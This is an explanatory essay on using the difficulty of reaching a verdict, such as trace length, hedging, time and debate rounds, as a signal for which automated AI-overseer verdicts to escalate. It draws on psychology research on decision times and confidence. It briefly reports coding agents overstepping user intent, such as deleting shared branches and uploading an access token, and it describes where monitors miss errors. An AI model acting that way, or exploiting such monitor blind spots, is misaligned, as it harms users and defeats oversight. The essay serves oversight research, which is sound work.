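# Can the difficulty of reaching a verdict serve as an uncertainty signal for AI oversight?

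## What is an automated overseer, and what signs of difficulty does it leave?

An automated overseer is an AI model that approves, rejects or grades the output or actions of another AI system. Its verdict is its decision on one case, which can be allow or block, correct or incorrect, or a grade. Overseers review code, mark students' answers, judge whether a search result fits a query, and check the commands that AI agents propose to run on people's computers.

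In an example of the last of these, a developer asks a coding agent (a language model that can run commands) to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the company's shared server and proposes a command to delete the ones that look old. Before the command runs, a second model receives the developer's request and the command, and returns "allow" or "block". The right verdict is "block", because the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine and the deletion is hard to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's log of real incidents. In another logged incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

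When an overseer wrongly allows an action, something can be permanently destroyed or leaked. Wrongly blocking an action usually only forces a retry, but if it happens often, users learn to switch the overseer off. In Anthropic's early tests, the overseer allowed 17% of 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones.

People cannot recheck every verdict, partly because there are too many. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). People also become less attentive as they review more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers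 and slipped one plainly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the overseer blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had none of their own work at stake, so developers guarding their own projects may do better, but one would expect anyone clicking through dozens of prompts to show a similar decline.

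People can therefore review only a few cases. Escalation means passing a case to a stronger model or a person instead of accepting the first verdict, and the hard part is choosing which cases to pass on. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 agent actions went to the overseer, which approved 713 and denied 7. A person can easily check the 7 denials. Any wrong approvals would be among the 713, and an operator with time to recheck only 20 of those needs some basis for choosing which 20.

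An operator might decide which verdicts to recheck by using a process signal, which is any measurement of how the overseer reached its verdict rather than what the verdict says. If wrong verdicts tend to follow long or wavering deliberation, the operator can recheck only the verdicts reached that way.

### The signals and how to measure them

Many overseers are reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. **Trace length**, the number of tokens (word pieces) in that text, is the easiest signal to collect. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning text from customers but reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each response, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands. An operator can therefore measure trace length without seeing the trace. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that the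 operator also doesn't have to change the prompt.

**Revisions**, the points where the judge changes its provisional answer, are harder to count. For example, the judge may lean towards "allow", notice that the branches are on a shared server, and switch to "block". Counting revisions requires access to the text and a rule for what counts as a provisional answer, so a person or another model has to mark up the trace. There may be many to mark, since Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) note in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that a single trace can explore and discard many candidate solutions.

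**Hedging words** such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait" are easy to count with a word list. Devic and colleagues built their list from the model's own statistics. At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Tokens that typically appear where the model spreads probability over many options are called "forking tokens", because the text could easily have gone another way there. The researchers took the 50 tokens with the widest spread on each dataset and counted how often they occurred in each trace. "Maybe" and "alternatively" were among the most informative. Longer traces have room for more of these tokens, so the count largely rises with length and adds little independent evidence.

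**Time taken** is the number of seconds before the overseer gives its verdict. It includes reasoning, network delays, queues and whatever else the overseer does before answering. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the overseer in the coding tool Cursor, which can open files to see what a script contains. A slow verdict from this overseer may only mean that it searched a large folder.

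When there are several judges, one sign of difficulty is the number of **rounds until the panel agrees**. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a model to decide whether a passage supports the answer to a query. One starts from "relevant" and the other from "irrelevant". In each round, both read the other's argument and give a fresh label, and the debate stops when the labels match. If they still differ after two rounds, which happened in 3.5% of cases, the case goes to a person along with the arguments. Revisions are easy to count because every round ends with a label. The round count is crude because the only possible results are agreement in round one, agreement in round two, or no agreement.

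The number of rounds in a debate can also reflect the stopping rule rather than the difficulty of the case. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a system that ends a debate once a judge model's scores show enough agreement. An easy school arithmetic problem took one round and 7.5 seconds. On a broader knowledge test, 99.5% of items ran to the maximum number of rounds because the scores barely differed between agreement and disagreement. A long debate on that test therefore did not indicate that the question was hard.

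### The two usual rivals

Process signals are an alternative to two established ways of estimating doubt, verbalized confidence and agreement. Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, typically a number from 0 to 100. Agreement is how often repeated samples of a model, or several judges, give the same answer. Del and colleagues compute agreement as the share of samples that match the majority answer. When they have several samples, they average the stated confidence over the samples in that majority.

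Agreement across runs and verbalized confidence can diverge on the same case. Gomes and McPeak looked for "flapping", where the same command receives "allow" in six runs and "block" in four. Agreement is then 0.6. If each of the six "allow" runs came with a stated confidence of 95, verbalized confidence would be 0.95, and an operator who ran the overseer only once would probably see a confident approval. Gomes and McPeak usually traced flapping to a policy or prompt that left the case open, which is a fault in the instructions more than in the judge.

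Measuring agreement across samples takes the most compute, because each extra sample requires another full trace. Verbalized confidence needs only one run and an added line in the prompt. Trace length is appealing largely because it can be measured from the run that produces the verdict, without extra sampling or a change to the prompt.

### Difficulty, effort and error

The difficulty of a case, the effort the judge spends on it and the probability that the verdict is wrong are separate quantities, and only the last matters for escalation. A long trace doesn't always come from a hard case, and the judge may still be likely to decide a hard case correctly.

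An overseer can work for a long time on a hard case and get it right. Devic and colleagues gave a model 10,000 mathematics problems that another model had rated for difficulty, and its reasoning traces were longer on harder problems even among correct answers. An overseer can also decide a hard case quickly because it missed what made the case hard. In the branch example, an overseer that misses the word "remote" in the command has nothing to deliberate about, so it returns a confident error, a wrong verdict reached without any sign of difficulty. Difficulty is also hard to measure, because ratings by a model, ratings by experts and the time a person needs may all rank the same cases differently.

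How much a model reasons about a case also depends on two things, the operator's effort setting and the model's response to the case. The setting applies to all cases. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports them all. Within a setting, the model still reasons more about some cases than others. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the same division for Claude, and Anthropic elsewhere compares the setting to a baseline that moves up or down while the model continues to adjust its effort to the problem.

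Only the chosen part can carry information about a particular case. A 2,000-token trace may be unusually long for an overseer on a low setting, which OpenAI uses for its command reviewer, but routine on a high one. Comparing raw lengths across settings or models is meaningless.

The two kinds of effort can even have opposite relationships to verdict quality. When the operator sets a higher level of effort, verdicts can improve. Trębacz and colleagues gave their code reviewer a larger reasoning budget, which mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. At a fixed setting, however, a longer trace may indicate a worse verdict. *U-Space* (2026) reports that wrong answers had a longer median trace on four question-answering tests, though with much overlap. Gomes and McPeak observed both effects together. Models on lower reasoning settings were not always faster, because a model that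 struggled with the policy or the command could spend more time and tokens and end with a worse answer.

Operators can also erase the signal unintentionally. A cap on output tokens cuts off the longest traces, so every trace that hits the cap looks equally long. Some overseers, such as the first stage of Anthropic's, answer most cases with a single token and no reasoning, which leaves no length to measure.

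### Ranking: the AUROC

Whether a signal picks out errors is an empirical question, and researchers usually answer it with a number called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the signal ranks a random wrong verdict as more doubtful than a random right one. Suppose an overseer has returned five verdicts, three right and two wrong, and trace length serves as the measure of doubt:

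| Verdict | Trace length in tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | right |
| B | 300 | right |
| C | 600 | wrong |
| D | 900 | right |
| E | 1,500 | wrong |

There are six ways to pair a wrong verdict with a right one. E is longer than A, B and D, so three pairs are in the correct order. C is longer than A and B but shorter than D, which adds two more. Five correct pairs out of six give an AUROC of 0.83. A tie would count as half. A useless signal scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect one scores 1. Many papers multiply the figure by 100. Some define it instead as the chance that a right answer gets the higher confidence, which gives the same number. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), on automated marking, uses the direction given here.

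A process signal is worth using only if it performs nearly as well as rival signals, such as stated confidence, or adds something to them. Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models on 17 question-answering tasks. Stated confidence from a single run had an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other sciences and 0.69 in the humanities, with law at only 0.57. Averaging stated confidence with agreement over two samples raised the three averages to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75. These models were answering questions, however, and the results may differ when a model judges another system's work.

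A certainty score can also get a good AUROC solely by separating easy cases from hard ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a certainty score of one. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of zero. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but within either question it is 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same score. An operator who gets one verdict per case could still use such a score to decide which cases to escalate, since most of the errors are on the hard question. It would not help them choose between two conflicting verdicts on the same command.

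### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order in which a signal ranks verdicts. Calibration measures how closely stated or inferred confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct. For example, nine in ten verdicts held with 90% confidence should be correct. A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Devic and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is right 70% of the time. Suppose it gives every right answer a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong answer 0.5. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. But the calibration is very poor, because answers marked 0.6 are always right and answers marked 0.5 are always wrong. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.7 × 0.4 plus 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.43. Now suppose the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores are useless for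 picking cases to recheck.

Milder versions of this mismatch occur in practice. Devic and colleagues asked the same model for its confidence in two ways on one set of medical questions. Fixed phrases such as "highly likely" gave a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.63, while numbers gave a worse calibration error (0.21) but a better AUROC (0.71). *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was poorly calibrated.

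Researchers disagree about which measure should take priority. Del and colleagues prefer AUROC, as do Devic and colleagues, because stated confidence is often poorly calibrated and a token count isn't a probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes AUROC for ignoring whether the confidence numbers are meaningful. For oversight, the better measure depends on the escalation rule. An operator with staff to recheck fifty verdicts a day needs only a ranking to pick the fifty most doubtful. A rule that escalates any approval with more than a 2% chance of error needs calibrated probabilities. To get them from trace length, the operator has to fit a conversion on past verdicts with known outcomes, and refit it whenever the model, the effort setting or the mix of cases changes.

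## Why would a slow verdict be more likely to be wrong?

An operator who rechecks the slowest verdicts assumes that slower verdicts are more likely to be wrong. The most fully developed reason to expect this comes from psychology, where researchers have used the drift-diffusion model since the 1970s to explain how long people take to make quick choices between two options and how often they choose wrongly. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) recounts how, during the Second World War, the statisticians Barnard and Wald independently worked out a rule for when to stop collecting data. The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of that rule.

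### Adding up evidence until it reaches a boundary

Suppose a judge has to choose between "allow" and "block". It takes in evidence a little at a time and keeps a running total of how far it favors one answer over the other. The total starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer. On average, new evidence moves the total towards the right answer, but the evidence is noisy, so some pieces move it the wrong way. The judge answers as soon as the total reaches either boundary, so it errs when noise carries the total to the wrong one first.

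Three quantities determine the outcome. The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, and it is high when the case is clear. The boundary separation, a, sets how much evidence the judge demands. The noise, s, is the size of the random fluctuations. Bogacz and colleagues give formulas that, in this notation, become:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(va/2s²)

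The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. Now set a = 2 and s = 1, with time in arbitrary units, and compare an easy case with a hard one:

| Case | Drift | Verdicts that are right | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |

If the judge decides 1,000 easy cases and 1,000 hard ones, it gets 119 of the easy cases and 378 of the hard ones wrong. So about three quarters of its errors come from the hard cases, which take longer. Wrong verdicts take 0.93 on average, and right ones take 0.85.

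The argument for rechecking slow verdicts rests entirely on their being more likely to concern hard cases, and in this example it is weak. Among nearly instant verdicts, 40% concern hard cases and 22% are wrong. Among verdicts reached at time 2, 63% concern hard cases and 28% are wrong. However long the judge takes, the error rate never exceeds 38%, the rate on hard cases. Time has an AUROC of only 0.53 as a signal of error here. Even a signal that perfectly separated hard cases from easy ones would reach only 0.67, because most verdicts on hard cases are right and some on easy cases are wrong. Time is a better signal when the easy cases are much easier than these.

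### Time reveals difficulty and nothing more

In this simplest version of the model, right and wrong verdicts on equally difficult cases take equally long. Flipping any path of the running total that ends at the wrong boundary gives a path that ends at the right boundary after the same time. The drift makes the flipped path more probable by a factor of exp(va/s²), regardless of how long the path took. The easy case above therefore has about 7.4 right verdicts for every wrong one among both the fastest and the slowest verdicts, and the hard case has about 1.6 among both.

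The judge stops when the total evidence reaches a fixed amount, so a slow verdict rests on as much evidence as a fast one, and the evidence only took longer to arrive. If all of an overseer's cases were equally hard, rechecking the slowest verdicts would therefore find no more errors than rechecking a random selection. This is why it matters so much whether trace length still predicts errors among equally hard cases.

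*Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) reports that experiments never show the identical times for errors and correct answers that early versions of the model predicted. Errors are reliably slower than correct answers when the task is difficult and people are careful, and reliably faster when it is easy and people hurry, so a usable model has to produce both patterns.

### What makes errors slow

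Errors become slower than correct answers when the drift varies between cases that look alike. *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998) illustrates this with two drift rates. At the higher rate, a person answers in 400 milliseconds and is right 95% of the time; at the lower rate, those figures are 600 milliseconds and 80%. When the two rates are mixed, correct answers take an average of 491 milliseconds and errors take 560.

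This is the same mixture as in the easy and hard example, except that the variation can now go unnoticed within one experimental condition. The same word may be easier to remember on one trial than on the next, or the person may pay less attention. Similarly, two deletion commands with the same difficulty rating may not be equally hard for a particular overseer model, so trace length could still predict errors among them while tracking only difficulty.

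Errors can also be slow because the judge requires less evidence as time passes. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), on human decisions in traffic, describes decision boundaries that narrow over time and urgency signals with a similar effect. A late verdict then rests on less evidence than a quick one, even when the cases are equally hard. An overseer that has to answer before it hits a token limit might show this pattern. But Ratcliff and colleagues caution that few of these alternative models have had extensive testing.

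### What makes errors fast

Errors can be faster than right verdicts when the starting point varies. Suppose that in the easy case, with a drift of 1, the total starts 0.5 closer to the right boundary half of the time and 0.5 closer to the wrong one the other half. When it starts closer to the wrong boundary, 36% of verdicts are wrong, and those errors take only 0.42 on average. When it starts closer to the right one, 3% are wrong. Overall, errors now average 0.46 and right verdicts 0.65, so an operator who rechecked the slowest verdicts would be checking the ones least likely to be wrong.

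A constant lean towards one answer also affects how long errors take. When people see one answer come up more often, their lean towards it can be modelled by moving the starting point closer to that answer's boundary (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008, *The Diffusion Decision Model*). Most commands that reach an overseer are harmless, so it would probably start closer to "allow". Wrong approvals would then be faster than correct blocks. But the formulas imply that a wrong approval takes exactly as long as a correct approval of an equally clear command. An operator looking for the few bad approvals among hundreds would again learn from verdict times only which commands were difficult.

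Closer boundaries shorten all decisions and add errors, but they don't by themselves make errors faster than correct answers. Errors become faster because variation in the starting point has more effect when the boundaries are close. Ratcliff and McKoon ran simulations that changed only the boundaries and kept the variation in starting point and drift the same. Errors were slower than correct answers at a separation of 0.16 and faster at 0.08.

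In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022) shifted people's boundaries by telling them to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others. The 32 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The researchers then split each person's errors into fast, medium and slow thirds. The fast third contained an average of 30 errors from the speed blocks and 14 from the accuracy blocks, while the slow third contained 15 and 29. Some of this difference arises because people answered everything faster in the speed blocks.

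Some language models also settle on too little evidence. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) told models to aim for 90% confidence and tracked how strongly they believed each possible answer as evidence came in. On one set of visual questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was more than 70% confident after the first piece of evidence in 46% of runs, compared with 13% for the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The small model was also slightly more confident when it was wrong (93%) than when it was right (89%).

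### Comparing judges can reverse the sign

Response caution is the amount of evidence a person demands before answering, represented in the model by the boundary separation. A more cautious judge is slower and more accurate. In the dot experiment, people took 650 milliseconds and were right 76.2% of the time when told to answer quickly, compared with 832 milliseconds and 78.8% when told to answer accurately. When Desender and colleagues fitted the model to these data, the boundaries were farther apart under the accuracy instructions, while the drift was about the same.

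Caution creates a trap for anyone who pools verdicts from several judges. Here are two judges deciding the same even mix of easy and hard cases as before:

| Judge | Boundary separation | Wrong on easy cases | Wrong on hard cases | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1 | 27% | 44% | 0.24 |
| Cautious | 3 | 5% | 32% | 1.75 |

Each judge's slower verdicts are wrong more often than that judge's faster ones. When the two judges' verdicts are pooled, however, most of the slow ones come from the cautious judge, who is wrong 18% of the time, and most of the fast ones come from the hasty judge, who is wrong 35% of the time. An operator who escalated the slowest verdicts in the pool would therefore mostly recheck the more accurate judge.

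Ability complicates this further, since a judge with a higher drift is both faster and more accurate. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 was the most accurate of the tested models at every level of puzzle difficulty and used tokens most efficiently. Kimi K2 consistently used the most tokens and did no better. A long average trace may therefore come from a careful model or a weak one, and an operator can't tell which from length alone.

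The model also helps explain how a higher effort setting can improve verdicts even though long traces at any one setting point to errors. Bogacz and colleagues consider a judge who must answer at a time set by someone else, based on which side of the midpoint the total is on. Accuracy then rises with the time allowed, from 60% after one unit to 69% after four on the hard case above. Extra time allowed by an operator gives the judge more evidence, even though a judge's own choice to take longer suggests that the evidence was weak. An effort setting isn't exactly a boundary or a deadline, however. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) argues from two models in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that changing it doesn't alter how well the models' effort matches that of people.

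### How well does this describe a language model?

The model applies almost literally when an operator asks language models about the same case repeatedly. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), each answer adds to a running log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the answers so far favor one label over the other, and the querying stops when the ratio crosses a boundary. This works as long as each answer adds new evidence. If an overseer misses the word "remote" every time it reads the branch-deletion command, more queries only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

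The diffusion model is only an analogy for a single reasoning trace. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to one-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and explicitly exclude reasoning tasks. Ratcliff and Rouder suggest that much longer decisions probably consist of several attempts, where the person abandons the early ones or doesn't trust them enough to answer.

The best-supported part of the analogy is that harder cases take longer. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, had 1,854 people and six reasoning models choose which of two invented social media posts more clearly broke a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, which made the most obvious cue useless, people took 31% longer and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer. Human time and trace length correlated at 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged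 over each pairing of slurs, but only at 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, which are what an operator has to act on. The task also had no right answers, so it can't show whether the longer verdicts were worse.

Trace length also depends on how much the model has to read. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven language models a series of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the drift-diffusion model, decision time should depend on how lopsided the count is. The language models did reason somewhat longer over close counts, but trace length grew far more with the number of letters, because the models recounted them. Similarly, a code reviewer's trace may be long only because the code change was long.

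Much of a trace can also come after the decision. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence and forced the model to answer, keeping only traces in which the reasoning had clearly helped. Confidence usually jumped in one step instead of climbing gradually. For one model on mathematics problems, the biggest jump was typically 4.6 times the second biggest. Gemma 4 often settled on its answer within the first 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The remaining text often contained hedging and rechecking that barely affected the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found an average of 760 tokens after the last change of answer. When psychologists fit their decision model, they estimate the time a person needs to take in the question and press the key separately from the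 decision time, but a raw token count combines the decision with all of this later text.

The part of the trace before the jump looks more like Ratcliff and Rouder's repeated attempts. Scalena and colleagues found that traces were 688 tokens long when the model first settled on a different answer, compared with 306 when it went straight to its final one. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that models also settle later on harder problems, 52% to 56% of the way through the trace compared with 30% to 34% on easy ones.

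A reasoning model may also consider many answers, while the drift-diffusion model has only two. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of every candidate answer at successive points in a trace by letting the model finish from each point many times. In some failures, the right answer was the most probable for a while before another overtook it, and in others it never led. The nearest equivalent to the second kind of failure in the drift-diffusion model is a drift towards the wrong boundary, which produces the wrong verdict sooner when the misleading evidence is stronger.

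## How well do people's slowness and sense of effort track their errors?

On most ordinary questions, people's slow answers are wrong more often than their quick ones, but the reverse is true on questions that mislead most people. In quizzes, memory tests, police lineups and exams, psychologists have measured how often misleading evidence makes people both quick and wrong, and how sure they feel when it does.

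### Ease as a clue

People who have just answered a question usually can't check whether they are right, so they judge partly by how easily the answer came. Psychologists call this ease fluency, and they call its use in judging one's own thinking (metacognition) metacognitive fluency. Experimenters usually measure fluency by how long a person takes to answer.

An answer can come easily for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Koriat's *Subjective Confidence in One’s Answers* (2008) describes an experiment in which people saw possible answers to quiz questions before the quiz. They later gave those answers faster and with more confidence. Koriat's *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012) describes another in which people who had to list four reasons for their answer ended up less confident than people who had to list one. Four reasons are harder to find, and that difficulty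 apparently lowered confidence more than the extra reasons raised it.

Two experiments at the Technion in Israel tested whether people stop relying on speed when speed is a poor guide. In the first, 69 engineering students solved 12 short problems that tend to suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some students, chosen at random, typed their answers, while the others picked from four options. All then rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

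Among the students who typed their answers, quick and slow answers were equally likely to be right. Choosing from a list of four options made the problems easier, and slow answers in that group were somewhat more likely to be wrong. But confidence fell with time at a similar rate in both groups, by 0.19 points per extra second for students who typed and 0.25 for those who chose from the list.

The second experiment used word puzzles without a built-in trap. The 28 students saw three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and had to find a fourth that goes with each of them ("apple"). A wrong candidate is usually easy to spot because it fits only one or two of the words. Slow answers were much more likely to be wrong, and confidence fell by 0.80 points per second. Confidence also fell with time among the right answers alone (by 0.51 points per second) and among the wrong ones alone (by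 0.41), although time can't predict correctness within a group of answers that are all right or all wrong.

People's confidence followed their speed whether speed was a good guide to accuracy, a moderate one or none at all. The students had other clues too, since they were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones that had taken equally long. Still, when a human reviewer is slow and reports low confidence, an operator shouldn't count these as two independent warnings.

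### Questions that mislead most people

For the 2008 paper, Koriat gave 41 students at the University of Haifa 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, and deliberately included some that mislead people. An example could be whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. He then sorted the questions by the students' answers. A clear majority was right on 35 questions and wrong on 13, and neither answer had a clear majority on the other 57.

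Koriat reports the link between answer time and correctness as a gamma correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Across all pairs of a right and a wrong answer from the same student, gamma is the share in which the right answer was slower minus the share in which it was faster. If no times are tied, the AUROC of slowness as a sign of error is (1 − gamma)/2. The table uses this conversion for his time figures and the equivalent one for low confidence, leaving out tied pairs.

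| Questions | Answers right | Average confidence | AUROC of slowness | AUROC of low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students right (35) | 81% | 78% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| No clear majority (57) | 53% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Most students wrong (13) | 23% | 69% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| All (105) | 58% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.62 |

On the 13 trick questions, both signals were misleading. Rechecking a student's slowest answers to them would have found fewer errors than rechecking a random selection. The trick questions made up 12% of the quiz but produced about 23% of the wrong answers. Students were also more confident on them than on the questions that divided the class, even though they did much better on the latter.

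Ignorance doesn't explain the reversal. Koriat split the students into a more and a less knowledgeable half, and both halves were more confident in their right answers on the ordinary questions and in their wrong answers on the trick ones. He later found the same reversal when people judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area.

Agreement between repeated answers, the usual alternative to process signals, failed on the same questions. When the students retook the whole quiz after a short break, they repeated 84% of their answers to the trick questions and 80% of their answers to the questions that divided the class. An operator who escalated only unstable answers would therefore have missed many of the trick questions.

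Koriat's overall figures are a poor guide to everyday accuracy because he deliberately included many misleading questions. With fewer of them, slowness would have had an AUROC above 0.52. How useful slowness is to an operator depends on how many of the overseer's cases are misleading, which the operator can't learn from answer times.

### Confidence as a vote among considerations

Koriat's interest in these reversals began with a puzzle from 1975. He had asked people to match pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know, such as "tuun" and "luk", with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". They were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Despite not knowing the languages, they also seemed to know when they were right, because accuracy rose from 54% for answers they called wild guesses to 66% for those they felt surest about.

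He attributes this to associations between sounds and meanings that people share and that usually favor the right answer. In a follow-up study, he included many pairs on which most people guess wrong. On those pairs, people were more confident when they chose the wrong match.

Koriat turned this into a general model in 2012. In this model, a person choosing between two answers thinks of a few considerations, which may be facts, images or hunches. Each counts as one vote. The person chooses the answer with more votes, and is more confident the more the votes agree. People with similar experience draw on much the same stock of considerations, so a person is more likely to give the same answer when asked again if that answer is also popular with other people.

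Suppose each consideration has a 70% chance of favoring answer A over answer B. A person draws seven, chooses the answer most of them favor, and feels surer the more they agree. The person will choose A 87% of the time. At least six of the seven considerations agree in 38% of the cases where the person chooses A, but in only 3% of the cases where they choose B. These percentages are the same whichever answer is true, so the person is usually right and surer when right only if A is true. If B is true, they are usually wrong and feel surer when wrong.

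To model response time, Koriat lets the person stop once three considerations in a row favor the same answer, or after a maximum number. If each consideration again has a 70% chance of favoring A and the maximum is seven, choosing A takes an average of 4.7 considerations and choosing B takes 5.5. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, by contrast, right and wrong answers to equally difficult cases take equally long. Slowness in Koriat's model is a sign that the person has chosen the less popular answer, and it is a sign of error only if the popular answer is true.

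People who answered the same questions five to seven times took longer when they gave the answer they chose less often. This happened with lines and shapes, but also with social beliefs and attitudes, such as support for capital punishment, where the experiment could not score answers as right or wrong. Students who took a general-knowledge quiz were also more likely to repeat answers they were confident in. They repeated 95% of the answers that had above-median confidence and 74% of the others.

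The model is a limited guide to oversight because it covers only choices between two options and gives every consideration the same weight. If a reviewer notices the word "remote" in a deletion command, that fact should outweigh any number of vague impressions that the command looks routine, but in the model it would count only as much as one of them.

### Asking the same person again

If confidence partly reflects how stable an answer feels, repeating an answer might raise confidence without making the answer any better. Two experiments tested this with 48 hard general-knowledge questions, such as which nation drinks the most Coca-Cola per person. Experimenters asked half of the questions once and half three times, and never revealed the correct answers. Two minutes later, they asked all 48 again and had people rate their confidence from 1 to 7.

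The 84 people in the first experiment answered faster and were slightly more confident on questions they had already seen three times, but they were no more accurate. Only about a quarter of their answers were right. The second experiment, with 55 people and a two-day gap, had the same result.

When the experimenters compared two possible causes of the rise in confidence, fluency (the answers came faster) and giving the same answer as before, only the repeated answer accounted for it. In the second experiment, speed also appeared to matter when they considered it alone, but both experiments favored repetition once they included both causes. The result calls for some caution because they hadn't planned this comparison before collecting the first set of data.

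People seem to treat their own earlier answer as evidence, although it is only the same opinion repeated. An operator who wants a second opinion should avoid asking a reviewer who remembers giving the first. Independent samples from a language model don't have this problem, because each run starts without the previous answer. When a follow-up question is asked in the same conversation, the model still has its earlier verdict in context, so giving the same verdict again may be weak evidence.

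### Children and harder tests

The difficulty of the test also affects how well answer time predicts accuracy, more for some people than for others. In *Response Latency as a Predictor of the Accuracy of Children's Reports* (2011), Ackerman and Koriat studied this in children aged about 8 and about 11, because courts often have to judge how far to trust a child's testimony.

In the easiest test, the children saw photographs of other children, each with a short description such as "danced at the party", and then chose which of two photographs matched a description. A second group of children did the same with five photographs. In the third test, children watched a five-minute slideshow about a family rescuing its cat from an electricity pole, then answered 30 questions with five options each. The table gives the AUROC of slowness within each child's answers, converted from gamma as before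 and averaged over the children.

| Test | Right at age 8 | Right at age 11 | AUROC at age 8 | AUROC at age 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs | 83% | 82% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Five photographs | 62% | 74% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Slideshow story | 71% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.82 |

On the two harder tests, answer time was a worse guide for the younger children than for the older ones, whose figures didn't drop at all. The gap was wider in an earlier study with general-knowledge questions, where the same conversion gives 0.62 for the younger children and 0.83 for the older ones. So the signal can weaken when a test is hard for the person taking it, even if the test isn't hard in general. But the two photograph tests had only about 20 children per age group, and different children took each test, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.72 could be partly chance.

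This is a reason for operators to measure a process signal separately for each overseer, since a signal that works for a strong overseer may be weaker for one working near the limit of its ability.

The children's confidence partly reflected their speed, but in all three tests, time still improved the prediction of accuracy after Ackerman and Koriat had taken stated confidence into account. This is the strongest argument for recording both time and confidence, provided that an operator works out from past cases how much each one adds.

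### Eyewitnesses and the 10-to-12-second rule

The most practical use of decision time has been in police lineups, where a witness views a suspect among people the police know to be innocent. In 2002, the psychologists Dunning and Perretta proposed that a boundary of 10 to 12 seconds best separates accurate identifications from mistaken ones. They reported that nearly 90% of identifications made faster than that were correct.

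Weber, Brewer and colleagues (2004), in *Eyewitness Identification Accuracy and Response Latency*, examined data from 3,213 people who had acted as witnesses in experiments. Accurate identifications were again faster than mistaken ones, but the time boundary that best separated the two ranged from 5 to 29 seconds across experiments, and even the best boundary often separated them poorly. In later experiments, the boundary shifted with the delay since the event and the number of faces in the lineup, both of which can change how long witnesses take overall. A fixed limit on trace length could fail in the same way, for example if an overseer started to receive longer commands.

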